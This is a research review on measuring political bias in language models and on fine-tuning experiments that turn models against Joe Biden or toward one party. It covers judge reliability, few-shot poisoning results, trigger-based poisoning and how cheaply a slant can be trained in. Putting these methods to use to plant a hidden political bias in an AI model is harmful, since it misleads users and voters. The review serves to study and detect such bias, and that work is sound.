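Bias by omission can escape all three rules. If Doyle also passed twelve bills, the list of five failed ones is badly one-sided, but it contains no negative word, and a judge given only this answer has no evidence that anything is missing. When Yan and colleagues read steered answers themselves, they also found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

A judge is more likely to notice an omission when it can compare two answers. In *Poli-Bias*, the judge sees a model's answers to two versions of a legal scenario with the countries swapped, so it can see when the model mentions a legal defence for one country but not the other. The judge scores five kinds of difference from 0 to 3, including imbalance in the arguments.

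Two long answers always differ somewhat. The argument score averaged 1.18 for countries in conflict or tension, but it was also 1.00 for fictional and uncontested countries, and 0.94 when the researchers reworded the opening sentence without swapping anything. Most of the measured imbalance was therefore ordinary variation between answers. For a single politician, a checklist of facts that a fair answer should include would catch omissions more directly, but choosing those facts is also a political judgement.

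### Whether judge models lean politically

All three rules depend on the judge, and a judge model may have a political slant. Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested for this in *PoliticsBench* with control answers. Their benchmark puts models through role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions and surveillance, and scores the answers from -100 (right) to 100 (left), so its signs are the opposite of Chen and colleagues'. They chose three judges that had shown different political leanings in their early tests: Grok 4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle.

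The judges gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average score of 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one -62.3. A balanced answer got 15.5 instead of 0. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judge models do not place neutral answers at the exact centre of the scale.

However, the scoring scheme may explain much of the 15.5. Judges rate ten traits from 0 to 20, and the benchmark counts five of them as liberal and five as conservative. "Nuanced pragmatism", the tendency to weigh competing values, is on the liberal list, and "moral certainty" is on the conservative list. A balanced answer will score high on pragmatism and low on moral certainty, and both move its score to the left. Suppose it gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for moral certainty and the middle value of 10 for everything else. Under the benchmark's weights, pragmatism then adds 7 points and the lack of moral certainty adds 6, so the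 answer scores 13 to the left even if the judge has no slant. The three judges also gave the balanced answer similar scores, with a standard deviation of 1.6, which is more consistent with an effect of the scheme they share than with each judge having its own lean.

The control answers show that the judges can tell obviously partisan answers apart and that the zero point of a scale needs checking, but not whether the judges are harsher on right-leaning answers. The right-leaning answer scored 78 points away from the balanced one and the left-leaning answer only 35, but one answer of each kind is very little evidence, and the right-leaning one may have been more extreme.

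Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu provide stronger evidence of a political lean in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025). They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, one at a time, into 450 sentences from European news, such as one about a person of limited means who helped solve a conflict. Seven models then rated the sentiment toward the named person. Since only the name changed, a reliable model should give each sentence the same rating every time.

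The researchers used entropy to measure how much a model's rating of a sentence varied with the politician's name. For one sentence, entropy is -Σ p log p, where p is the share of names that received each rating. It is 0 if all the names get the same rating and grows as the ratings spread out. The average across sentences was above 0 for every model in all six languages tested. The models rated right-wing and far-right politicians more negatively than others in identical sentences, and larger models did so more strongly.

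One of the seven was GPT-4o mini, the model that Bowen and colleagues used as their judge. It rated politicians from left-libertarian parties more positively and those from right-authoritarian parties more negatively. This is less of a problem for their results because they compared each model's answers about Biden before and after fine-tuning. If GPT-4o mini always rates answers about Biden slightly too favorably, most of that bias cancels out. It would not cancel out in a comparison between Biden and a right-wing politician.

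Subtraction also fails if fine-tuning changes something else that affects the judge's scores, such as spelling. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to answers about social stereotypes. Judges were then far more likely to switch from "neutral" to "biased" than the reverse. At a realistic level of combined noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2 percent of its decisions and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B about 12 percent. The study did not cover politics, but a model fine-tuned on raw forum posts may well start to write like a forum user, and some of the slant a weak judge finds in it could then come from its spelling.

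One remedy is to hide the names. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians with invented people of the same sex, age and country, which made the ratings more consistent and in most cases slightly more accurate. *Poli-Bias* masked the countries' names and had its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, score a subset of pairs again. The scores hardly changed. Their agreement with the original scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 when the judge repeated the task with the names visible.

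The two findings are compatible. A judge rating a single ambiguous sentence has little to rely on besides its associations with the name, whereas the *Poli-Bias* judge compares two long answers about the same events. Bowen and colleagues' judge is between these two, since it reads a full answer but has nothing to compare it with. Masking the name would also be harder for a politician than for a country in an invented scenario, because the laws, dates and opponents in an answer about Biden's presidency would still identify him.

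### Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually defend a judge model by showing that people agree with it, but the percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If two raters each label 90 percent of answers neutral and 10 percent hostile at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two raters with the same label rates who agreed on 85 percent of the answers would have a kappa of only (0.85 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82), or about 0.17.

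Kappa between GPT-4 and each of Chen and colleagues' three human raters was between 0.70 and 0.73, which is good for a task like this. Measured against the first human rater, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.92 for left-leaning answers and 0.85 for right-leaning ones, but only 0.42 for neutral ones. GPT-4 is therefore better at telling left from right than at deciding whether an answer is partisan. This hardly matters when scoring a model fine-tuned on strongly partisan text, but it matters a good deal for an ordinary chatbot, because most of its answers may be close to the boundary between neutral and partisan.

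In *Poli-Bias*, two people scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. They agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.75, while Claude, as a judge, agreed with them at 0.50. The researchers picked half of the pairs because they were especially contentious. On the other half, a random sample, Claude's agreement with the two people was 0.69, and their agreement with each other was 0.81. Claude therefore came fairly close to human agreement on the random sample but did much worse on the contentious pairs.

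*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also tested its three judge models on 100 answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least. Their average left-right rating had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of three human ratings, so it accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the human average. That is enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers, but too little to trust the rating of a single answer.

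Human raters are also an imperfect standard. The sycophancy study used three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, who may share a political outlook. None of these checks compared left-wing with right-wing raters, the natural way to test whether a judge's idea of neutral favors one side.

### Consistent judges and panels of judges

A judge model can give the same rating every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on choosing the better of two answers in general tasks. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position in the pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer in its favoured position about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge.

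The order in which a judge sees answers matters for paired prompts, so *Poli-Bias* had every pair judged in both orders and averaged the results. All three scoring rules avoid this problem because the judge rates one answer at a time. A judge could still have a consistent political lean, such as always taking one point off for conservatives, and no test of consistency would detect it.

GPT-4o mini was among the weakest of the 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, its kappa with human preferences was 0.40, the third lowest. Newer judges are clearly better at some tasks. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88 and GPT-4o mini 0.33. The gap was much smaller on MT-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.49. Rating how an answer treats a politician is probably more like judging preferences than checking a calculation,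 so replacing an old judge with a new one may help less than the JudgeBench results suggest.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. *Poli-Bias* used a second judge, GLM-4.7, to score every pair. On a 15-point scale, its averages for the pairs of countries in conflict or tension were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's. Yet the two judges ranked the seven tested models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. A different judge may therefore produce a similar ranking, but scores from papers that used different judges should not be compared directly.

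Taking a vote or an average across several judges works well if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority only about 10 percent of the time. If all three are wrong about the same answers, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that real judges are much closer to the second case. When they sampled several votes from the same Qwen3 model on a difficult test of paired answers, the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. That model was no better than chance with one vote, so even independent votes would not have made it accurate. But the errors of the stronger MiniMax models were also correlated, at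 0.66 to 0.71, and panels that mixed model families did worse than they would have with independent errors.

Agreement between judges does not rule out a political lean they all share. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* agreed closely throughout the role-plays, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91, which Khetan and Khetan reasonably take as a sign that no single judge dominates the results. Choosing judges with different leanings is also better than sampling one judge three times. But models trained on much the same web text may still share a lean, in which case they would agree and all be wrong in the same direction.

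## Steering a model for or against one politician

The best-documented attempts to turn a model against a politician are two early experiments that targeted Joe Biden. Yan and colleagues published theirs in 2023, using small open models that are now long out of date. Bowen and colleagues followed in 2024 with 24 newer open models and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Both teams found that a few dozen hostile answers can be enough to turn a model against him. Some later tests on newer models had similar results, but they are much smaller or measure something slightly different.

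### How few examples it took

Yan and colleagues worked mainly with Alpaca 7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama model on 52,000 machine-written instruction-response pairs. They repeated this fine-tuning but replaced a small number of the pairs with biased ones about Biden, OpenAI or abortion, one topic at a time. ChatGPT wrote the requests. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers, with an added instruction to make the sentiment toward the topic subtly more negative. Yan and colleagues left that instruction out of the training data, so each biased pair contained an ordinary request and a somewhat hostile answer.

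The researchers then gave each trained model 200 held-out requests about Biden and counted the negative answers. The ordinary Alpaca gave none. With 26 biased pairs, or 0.05 percent of the training set, 26 percent of the answers were negative. With 52 pairs the figure was about 40 percent, and with 520 it was 44.5 percent. Using 1,040 pairs made no further difference.

Only seven of Alpaca's ordinary pairs mention Biden, so the 26 biased pairs, out of 52,000 in total, made up nearly four-fifths of the fine-tuning data about him. With 520 biased pairs, the share was about 99 percent. If the ordinary data had included several hundred fair answers about Biden, 26 hostile ones would probably have had much less effect.

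Two comparison runs help to show what caused the change. In one, the 520 added pairs about Biden had unbiased answers, and only 0.5 percent of the trained model's answers were negative, so extra attention to Biden was not the cause. In the other, text-davinci-003 got the same negative instruction but answered randomly chosen requests, most of them unrelated to Biden. After training on those pairs, 10.5 percent of the model's answers were negative, so the hostile answers had to be about Biden to have their full effect.

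Fine-tuning also worked better than prompting. When the researchers told the ordinary Alpaca in each request to be more negative about Biden, only 11 percent of its answers were. Alpaca 7B was poor at following such instructions, so the result might well differ with a current model.

GPT-4 rated the steered model's answers to general requests 5.0 out of 10, close to the 5.1 it gave the ordinary Alpaca. On requests about Biden, however, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3. A developer would therefore have missed the change by testing only general ability, but would have had a good chance of noticing a problem in the answers about Biden.

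### Why the effect levelled off

Yan and colleagues think the levelling off comes from the test requests. Some ask for a plain fact, such as whom Biden served under as vice president. Others ask for praise, such as an introduction to his key achievements. A model can't answer either kind negatively without answering badly, so the share of negative answers stays well below 100 percent however many biased pairs the training set contains.

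The researchers also gave text-davinci-003 the test requests with an instruction to be more negative or more positive. The table shows the share of its answers that had the intended sentiment.

| Topic and direction | Alpaca 7B, ordinary | Alpaca 7B, trained on 520 biased pairs | text-davinci-003, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
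| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

In the negative runs, Alpaca ended up within five points of text-davinci-003 on every topic. Since text-davinci-003 wrote the training answers under the same instruction, probably more than half of the "biased" answers about Biden were not negative. Alpaca seems to have copied that mixture of negative and other answers, and more examples of the same mixture would not make it more hostile than its source. If it were trained only on strongly hostile answers, its negativity might level off at a higher point.

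### Upward steering and the abortion result

Steering Alpaca in Biden's favour raised the share of positive answers by 10.5 points, from 82.5 to 93 percent, while steering against him raised the share of negative answers by 44.5 points. The positive share could have risen by at most 17.5 points, and it rose by 60 percent of that, so the difference doesn't mean that models are easier to turn against a politician than in his favour. These figures also don't measure whether the positive answers became warmer.

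The difference between topics is harder to explain. Negative answers about OpenAI rose by 66 points, but those about abortion rose by only 22. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama's pretraining data included much more about abortion, which people have argued about for decades, than about OpenAI, which was fairly new. On this view, fine-tuning overrides an attitude more easily when the pretraining data contains little about the topic.

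Attitudes fixed in pretraining may partly explain why Alpaca moved less on abortion, but two results in the table cast doubt on this. Even when told to be negative, text-davinci-003 was negative in only 34 percent of its answers about abortion, compared with 76.5 percent of its answers about OpenAI. The training answers about abortion were therefore probably much milder, which may be why Alpaca moved less. Alpaca also moved 37.5 points when the researchers steered it in favour of abortion, more than it moved upward on either of the other topics, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed attitude.

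Training a model on equally negative answers about both topics could distinguish between the explanations. The question matters when the topics are politicians because a head of government appears in far more web text than a newly elected state legislator. If Yan and colleagues are right, a model is easier to steer for or against the lesser-known politician.

### Whether other people are affected

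Yan and colleagues tested whether the hostility would spread to other people by giving the model steered against Biden 200 requests about each of nine others. Negative answers about Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, rose from 0 to 1.5 percent, a difference of about three answers. Negative answers about Donald Trump rose from 35.5 to 36 percent, a difference of about one answer. For the other seven people, who included Elon Musk and Isaac Newton, the rate changed by no more than 1.5 points in either direction.

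Steering on the other topics showed slightly stronger signs of spreading to related ones. When Yan and colleagues steered the model against OpenAI, negative answers about DeepMind, a rival AI company, rose from 6.2 to 11.5 percent. Steering against abortion raised negative answers about euthanasia from 7.3 to 10.2 percent. The researchers conclude that steering tends to affect closely related topics a little more but is still narrow.

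The test covers only answers about named people, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more negative about the Democratic Party, or about Biden's policies when a request didn't name him. The result may also depend on the rest of the training data. Alpaca's other 51,000 or so pairs were ordinary requests and answers, which probably helped confine the negativity to Biden.

### Twenty-four open models and GPT-4

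Bowen and colleagues started from finished chat models instead of a base model. Each of their training sets had 5,000 examples. Of these, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were hostile answers about Biden from Biased News, the set in which Claude 3 imitated a Fox News personality. The rest were book passages for the model to continue. The researchers trained 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs, or full passes through the training set.

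After each epoch, GPT-4o mini scored the model's answers to 50 held-out questions about Biden, giving a sentiment bias score between -1 (for him) and 1 (against him). The main result, which the researchers call the learned score, is the change in this score from the baseline.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the most striking results. All three became significantly biased, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o nearly reached the maximum score of 1 after five epochs. A score that high requires a detailed, persuasive attack on Biden in almost every answer.

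The effect is much stronger than in Alpaca, which gave negative answers to fewer than half of the requests. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned an earlier version of GPT-3.5, but only 29 percent of its answers were negative, up from 0.5 percent for the unsteered model. The training data is one likely reason for the difference, since text-davinci-003's answers were meant to be subtly negative while Claude 3 imitated an outspoken partisan. The tests also differed. Claude 3 wrote Bowen and colleagues' test questions together with the training questions, and a question about Biden's leadership is easier to answer with hostility than a question about whose vice president he was.

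Another problem is that only the hostile examples about Biden had a user asking a question; the rest were book passages. A model could have learned to answer any question in the style of an angry commentator, whatever the subject. Bowen and colleagues tested only questions about Biden, so they can't rule this out. Alpaca's training set doesn't have this weakness, so the older experiment is better evidence that a model can learn a slant limited to one person.

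OpenAI blocked the run that would have fine-tuned GPT-4o without hostile examples, so it is unknown how much the book passages alone changed its answers about Biden. The passages are unlikely to account for much of a near-maximum score, because training on novels wouldn't normally make a model attack a president. The missing run would be a serious problem if the score had shifted only slightly.

### Whether larger models pick up slant more easily

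Bowen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models are more susceptible. They fitted this equation to the open models' results:

learned score = constant for the model series + constant for the poisoning rate + β × log(number of parameters)

The constants remove differences between series and between poisoning rates, so β reflects comparisons such as a small Llama 3 against a large one. A positive β means larger models learned more hostility.

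After five epochs, β was 0.040 (standard error 0.017, p = 0.022). It was also significant after four epochs. After one, two and three epochs, β was positive but smaller, and not significant (p = 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08). The evidence for an effect of size is therefore moderate and depends on how long the training lasts.

The effect is also fairly small. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such work, a model with ten times as many parameters has a learned score about 0.09 higher. Going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.15, on a scale from -1 to 1. The standard error may also understate the uncertainty. Bowen and colleagues describe the standard errors as clustered by model in one place and by model series in another. If they are clustered by series, there are only eight clusters, and standard errors based on so few tend to be too small.

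Google's Gemma 2 was the one series that clearly went the other way, with larger models learning less hostility (an estimated slope of -0.141 after five epochs). Bowen and colleagues had picked out Gemma 2 because it looked unusual, and the most extreme of eight results is likely to be partly luck. The slope was still negative after they corrected for this in two ways. They suggest that it may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Alternatively, the large Gemma 2 models may be normal and the smallest one unusually easy to steer, since it was more susceptible than other models of about its size.

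Without Gemma 2, the effect of size is significant after every epoch. But that isn't a good reason to ignore the series, because a developer choosing a model can't tell in advance whether it will behave like Gemma 2 or like the others.

Model size seems to matter more when there are fewer hostile examples. In an exploratory analysis of the Biden data, Bowen and colleagues found that after three or more epochs the slope was steeper at lower poisoning rates. They estimate that after five epochs, cutting the hostile examples from 100 to 25 adds about 0.09 to the slope, more than twice the average slope of 0.040. This may be because 100 examples are enough for both small and large models, while 25 are enough only for models that learn quickly. But the pattern was reversed after one epoch, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

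Yan and colleagues used LoRA to train Alpaca models of four sizes, each on 520 biased pairs. The share of answers about Biden that were negative rose from 33 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model to 40.5 percent in the 65-billion-parameter model. The next table shows how many percentage points higher this share was in each model than in an unsteered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
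|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.5 | 58.0 | 3.5 |
| 13 billion | 34.0 | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 billion | 38.0 | 60.5 | 9.5 |
| 65 billion | 40.0 | 67.0 | 12.5 |

The increase for Biden could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 200 answers. The largest model gained the most on all three topics, which is more convincing. With full fine-tuning, however, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the levelling off.

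In the later experiment, Bowen and colleagues used only LoRA on their open models and thought that full fine-tuning was unlikely to change the conclusions much. In the earlier experiment, with the same number of biased pairs, 33 percent of Alpaca 7B's answers about Biden were negative after LoRA and 44.5 percent after full fine-tuning. For abortion, the figures were 16 and 32 percent. Other training settings may also have differed, so LoRA may not explain the whole gap, but experiments that use only LoRA could understate how far fine-tuning can shift a model.

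*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used preference tuning to train 22 models to mention a chosen name, such as Trump, whenever a request ended with a certain phrase. Larger models were more susceptible in some series and less in others, so comparing only two models can give a misleading picture of the effect of size. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters mentioned Trump 96 percentage points more often than a clean model, but the version with 13 billion parameters did so only 2 points more often. The test counts both friendly and hostile mentions, so it doesn't measure sentiment.

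### Tests on newer models

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the Alpaca experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. They wanted to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and needed a model with a known bias. They added 50 of Yan and colleagues' biased pairs about Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instruction-response pairs. Negative answers rose by 40 percent for Biden and 60 percent for abortion, compared with a model trained on LIMA alone.

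This confirms that the data also works on a later model, but it is a poor measure of the size of the effect. The test had only ten questions per topic, so the increases probably amount to four and six answers. Each question also had the model choose between a critical and a favourable statement, and that choice is easier to shift than the tone of a whole essay. Answers about abortion shifted more than answers about Biden, the reverse of the result in Alpaca, but a difference of two answers is too small to mean much.

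In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to make several more recent models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, more likely to name Ronald Reagan as a favourite. The strength of the effect varied widely.

Few researchers have studied this question. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found only four papers on instruction tuning in which a concept, such as a person or a topic, triggers the planted behaviour. None of the results described here gives a reliable estimate of how many hostile examples would turn one of today's leading models against a politician.

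### What follows for accidental imbalance

Bowen and colleagues designed their experiment around a developer who collects unbalanced data by mistake. Their results, together with those from Alpaca, make it plausible that this could happen unnoticed. Suppose a city fine-tunes an assistant on 5,000 documents about local services. By chance, 25 of them (0.5 percent) are angry questions and answers about a former mayor, who appears nowhere else in the data. A check of a few hundred random documents might find only one or two of the angry ones, but the assistant could still end up hostile whenever someone asks about the mayor.

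The results are much less informative about a well-known politician in a large news archive, which would also include neutral and favourable articles. Yan and colleagues found that unbiased answers about Biden weakened the effect, so an archive in which four out of five articles are critical would probably shift a model less than Biased News did. Neither experiment used news articles or trained a model to edit them, so the size of the difference is unknown.

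It is also unclear how the results carry over to larger training sets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that almost the same number of bad examples was enough to poison models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on 20 times as much clean data. If political slant worked the same way, a few dozen hostile answers would bias a model as much among two million examples as among 5,000. But that study planted hidden triggers, which ordinary text hardly ever contains, so the extra clean data did not counteract them. A larger collection of ordinary text usually contains more about a president, some of it fair, which could offset the hostile answers, but the additional text may not mention an obscure politician at all.

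Fu and colleagues found that the share of biased examples matters. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, each additional percentage point of biased data made mentions of Trump about six times as frequent. Such growth has to stop before mentions reach 100 percent, just as the negative answers in Alpaca levelled off. Below that point, halving the number of biased examples could reduce the effect by much more than half, so a developer who finds and removes only some of them may still reduce the bias considerably.

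Both of the main experiments on sentiment used Biden, and Bowen and colleagues trained their models only against him. Alpaca's answers before steering suggest that the same training could give quite different results for another politician. At that point, 35.5 percent of its answers about Trump were negative, compared with none of its answers about Biden. Hostile training would therefore have had less room to increase the share of negative answers for Trump than for Biden, and favourable training would have had much more room to improve the answers about Trump.

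## Training on text from one political side

In the experiments about Joe Biden, researchers mixed a few dozen hostile answers into otherwise ordinary data. Other researchers have trained models on whole bodies of partisan text, such as newspaper archives and millions of tweets, whose writers take a side on almost everything. A model trained on such text could learn the side's opinions, its hostility to the other side, or its vocabulary, or it could simply get better at imitating the side when a user asks. Most of the studies tested for only one or two of these effects, so two models that both count as "right-leaning" may have little in common.

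### News articles and forum posts

The early experiments used models far smaller than today's. *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020) fine-tuned two copies of the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, one on 85,664 left-leaning news articles and the other on 44,004 right-leaning ones. Each copy then wrote slanted articles from the openings of real ones, and a classifier checked which way the generated articles leaned.

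For a more careful comparison, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, assembled six text collections of similar size. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text each had one collection from news outlets and one from Reddit. The researchers used a classifier to remove text that might be hateful, so that they could study the effect of "clean" partisan writing. They then trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on each collection. RoBERTa, another 2019 model, fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The training used plain text, as in pretraining, with no questions and answers.

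Feng and colleagues measured opinions with the much criticised political compass test, which gives an economic and a social score, each from -10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement". They compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and counted a gap of more than 0.3 as a strong opinion.

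Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved the model's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. News text had the larger effect on the economic score, moving it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text, perhaps because newspapers write more about the economy and forum users argue more about social issues. Training for longer or on more text didn't push the model to the extremes.

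Partisan articles contain a good deal of the other side's language, which may partly explain the small effect of news. *Qbias* (2023) found that models became more slanted when they trained on headlines than on full articles. Its explanation is that articles often quote people the writer disagrees with, so a model trained on the articles also learns to produce those quotations.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false news. They trained all versions on the same examples, so any difference had to come from the earlier partisan text or from chance. On false news, balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on true and false items) was 88.8 percent for the original RoBERTa, 88.6 percent for the version trained on left-leaning news, and 86.0 percent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

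The left-leaning and right-leaning versions were each less sensitive to false stories from outlets on their own side. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false item that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, Michigan, and both right-leaning versions accepted one about Donald Trump and crime.

For hate speech against a given group, the versions' scores differed by only a point or two, and the pattern was not entirely consistent. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the right-leaning Reddit version. The researchers conclude that right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against dominant groups, such as men. The right-leaning news version had the best score for men, but the right-leaning Reddit version had the worst.

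These tests show that a model can treat the two sides differently even when no one asks for its opinion, but they don't show that it has beliefs about Flint. A model trained on thousands of similar articles may simply treat a false story in that familiar style as more normal.

### Hostility in partisan tweets

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) measured hostility instead of opinions. They fine-tuned twelve models from the older GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. Each model then completed sentences starting with "We are" or "They are", and a classifier labelled the sentences positive, neutral or negative.

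Before fine-tuning, the odds that a sentence was negative were 1.82 times as high for "They are" as for "We are". Afterwards they were 6.5 times as high. The paper describes this as almost seven times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 10 percent of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 6.5 would mean that about 42 percent of its "They are" sentences were negative, or about four times as many. With the earlier ratio of 1.82, about 17 percent would be negative.

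Fine-tuning also increased favouritism, raising the odds of a positive sentence for "We are" from 86 percent higher than for "They are" to 361 percent higher. But the models became less positive overall, and the largest change was in how they wrote about "them". After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 completed one sentence as "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

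Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 separately on tweets from each party's supporters. Both sets greatly increased the model's hostility and favouritism, and the Republican set increased them more. That difference could have come from the mix of users or the events they were reacting to. The study used one small model and one collection of tweets, so it is weak evidence about which party's supporters are more hostile in general.

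A further experiment makes it fairly clear that the hostile tweets caused the hostility. Removing half of the positive sentences about the writer's own group, half of the negative ones about other groups, or half of both reduced the two biases only slightly. Removing all the sentences of both kinds reduced them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it.

Fu and colleagues' results on mentions of Trump suggested that removing half of the biased examples could reduce the effect by more than half. The difference is probably due to quantity, because removing half of the hostile tweets from a large partisan collection still leaves many.

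### One model that can take either side

In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, to produce both liberal and conservative views. They used 4.7 million tweets by liberals and as many by conservatives, and inferred users' politics from the political accounts each user followed. Each tweet served as the answer to an instruction such as "Generate a conservative perspective", which also named the subject if the tweet mentioned a common one.

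The fine-tuned model then wrote 1,000 responses on each of 16 issues, and the researchers compared the responses with real tweets on stance, emotion and moral language. One measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the share of the model's responses in a category and q is the share of real tweets in that category. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

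The training helped with stances on COVID-19. The divergence fell in nine of ten comparisons (five issues for each of two sides), although the training tweets ended in April 2020, before vaccines were available. On abortion, the divergence rose in seven of ten comparisons. Without this training, Llama 2 already matched real stances on abortion quite well when the instruction named a side, so there was less room for improvement.

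On abortion, emotions showed the opposite pattern to stances. The divergence fell in all ten comparisons, for example from 2.33 to 0.27 for liberals on whether a fetus is a person. But this may mostly mean that the model had learned to sound like Twitter. The researchers also measured how often the model assigned each emotion to the side that expresses it more, and it got worse at this on most of the abortion issues. On religious concerns, the share it assigned correctly fell from 82 to 55 percent.

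Some of the paper's other figures look unreliable. With only three stances, the share the model gets right on an issue should be a multiple of a third, but the figures for COVID-19 are 80 and 90 percent. These nearly match the figures for moral language and probably ended up in the wrong table.

### Less data and cheaper hardware

Giving a model a political slant takes far less text than millions of tweets. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. LeftWingGPT was trained on text from publications such as *The Atlantic* and on book excerpts by writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT's training data included text from *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell. DepolarizingGPT was trained on a book and other material that try to integrate the two sides' views. All three training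 sets also included GPT-3.5's answers to political questions.

Rozado gave the models 11 political questionnaires. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT moved toward their intended sides, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. In a 2025 retest for *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, the left and right versions again scored as intended. The machine-written answers in the training data resemble the questionnaires much more closely than the magazine essays do, so they may have caused most of the shift. Training one copy on the essays and another on the answers would have shown whether they did.

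Agiza and colleagues compared training formats in PoliTune. Raw social media posts moved a model on the political compass inefficiently, but posts formatted as instruction-response pairs moved Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the intended side. GPT-4 also graded the models' answers to questions about subjects such as Trump and Sanders from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the right-leaning models' scores approached 20 during training. Feng and colleagues got mostly small shifts from plain text. Together, these results suggest that the question-and-answer format matters a good deal, at least for tests that also consist of questions.

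Paschalides and colleagues used the cheapest hardware, a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, to give three small models five different political positions. More recently, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, shifted the political position of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, by fine-tuning it on 200 answers about economics. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers in a dry academic style, without mentioning any party or politician.

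| Fine-tuned model | Text from one side | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, either side on request | 4.7 million tweets | One A100 graphics card for 90 hours |
| RightWingGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 31,848 snippets, 6.8 million tokens | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Llama 3 8B, right-leaning | 9,000 instruction-response pairs | One A40 graphics card |
| Mistral 7B, conservative right | 4,411 question-answer pairs, plus other tasks | One T4 graphics card |
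| GPT-4.1, right-leaning economics | 200 question-answer pairs | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |

The table shows that anyone who can rent a single graphics card or pay for a commercial service can train a model to favor one political side. It doesn't give the smallest training set each model needed, because the researchers mostly tried only one size.

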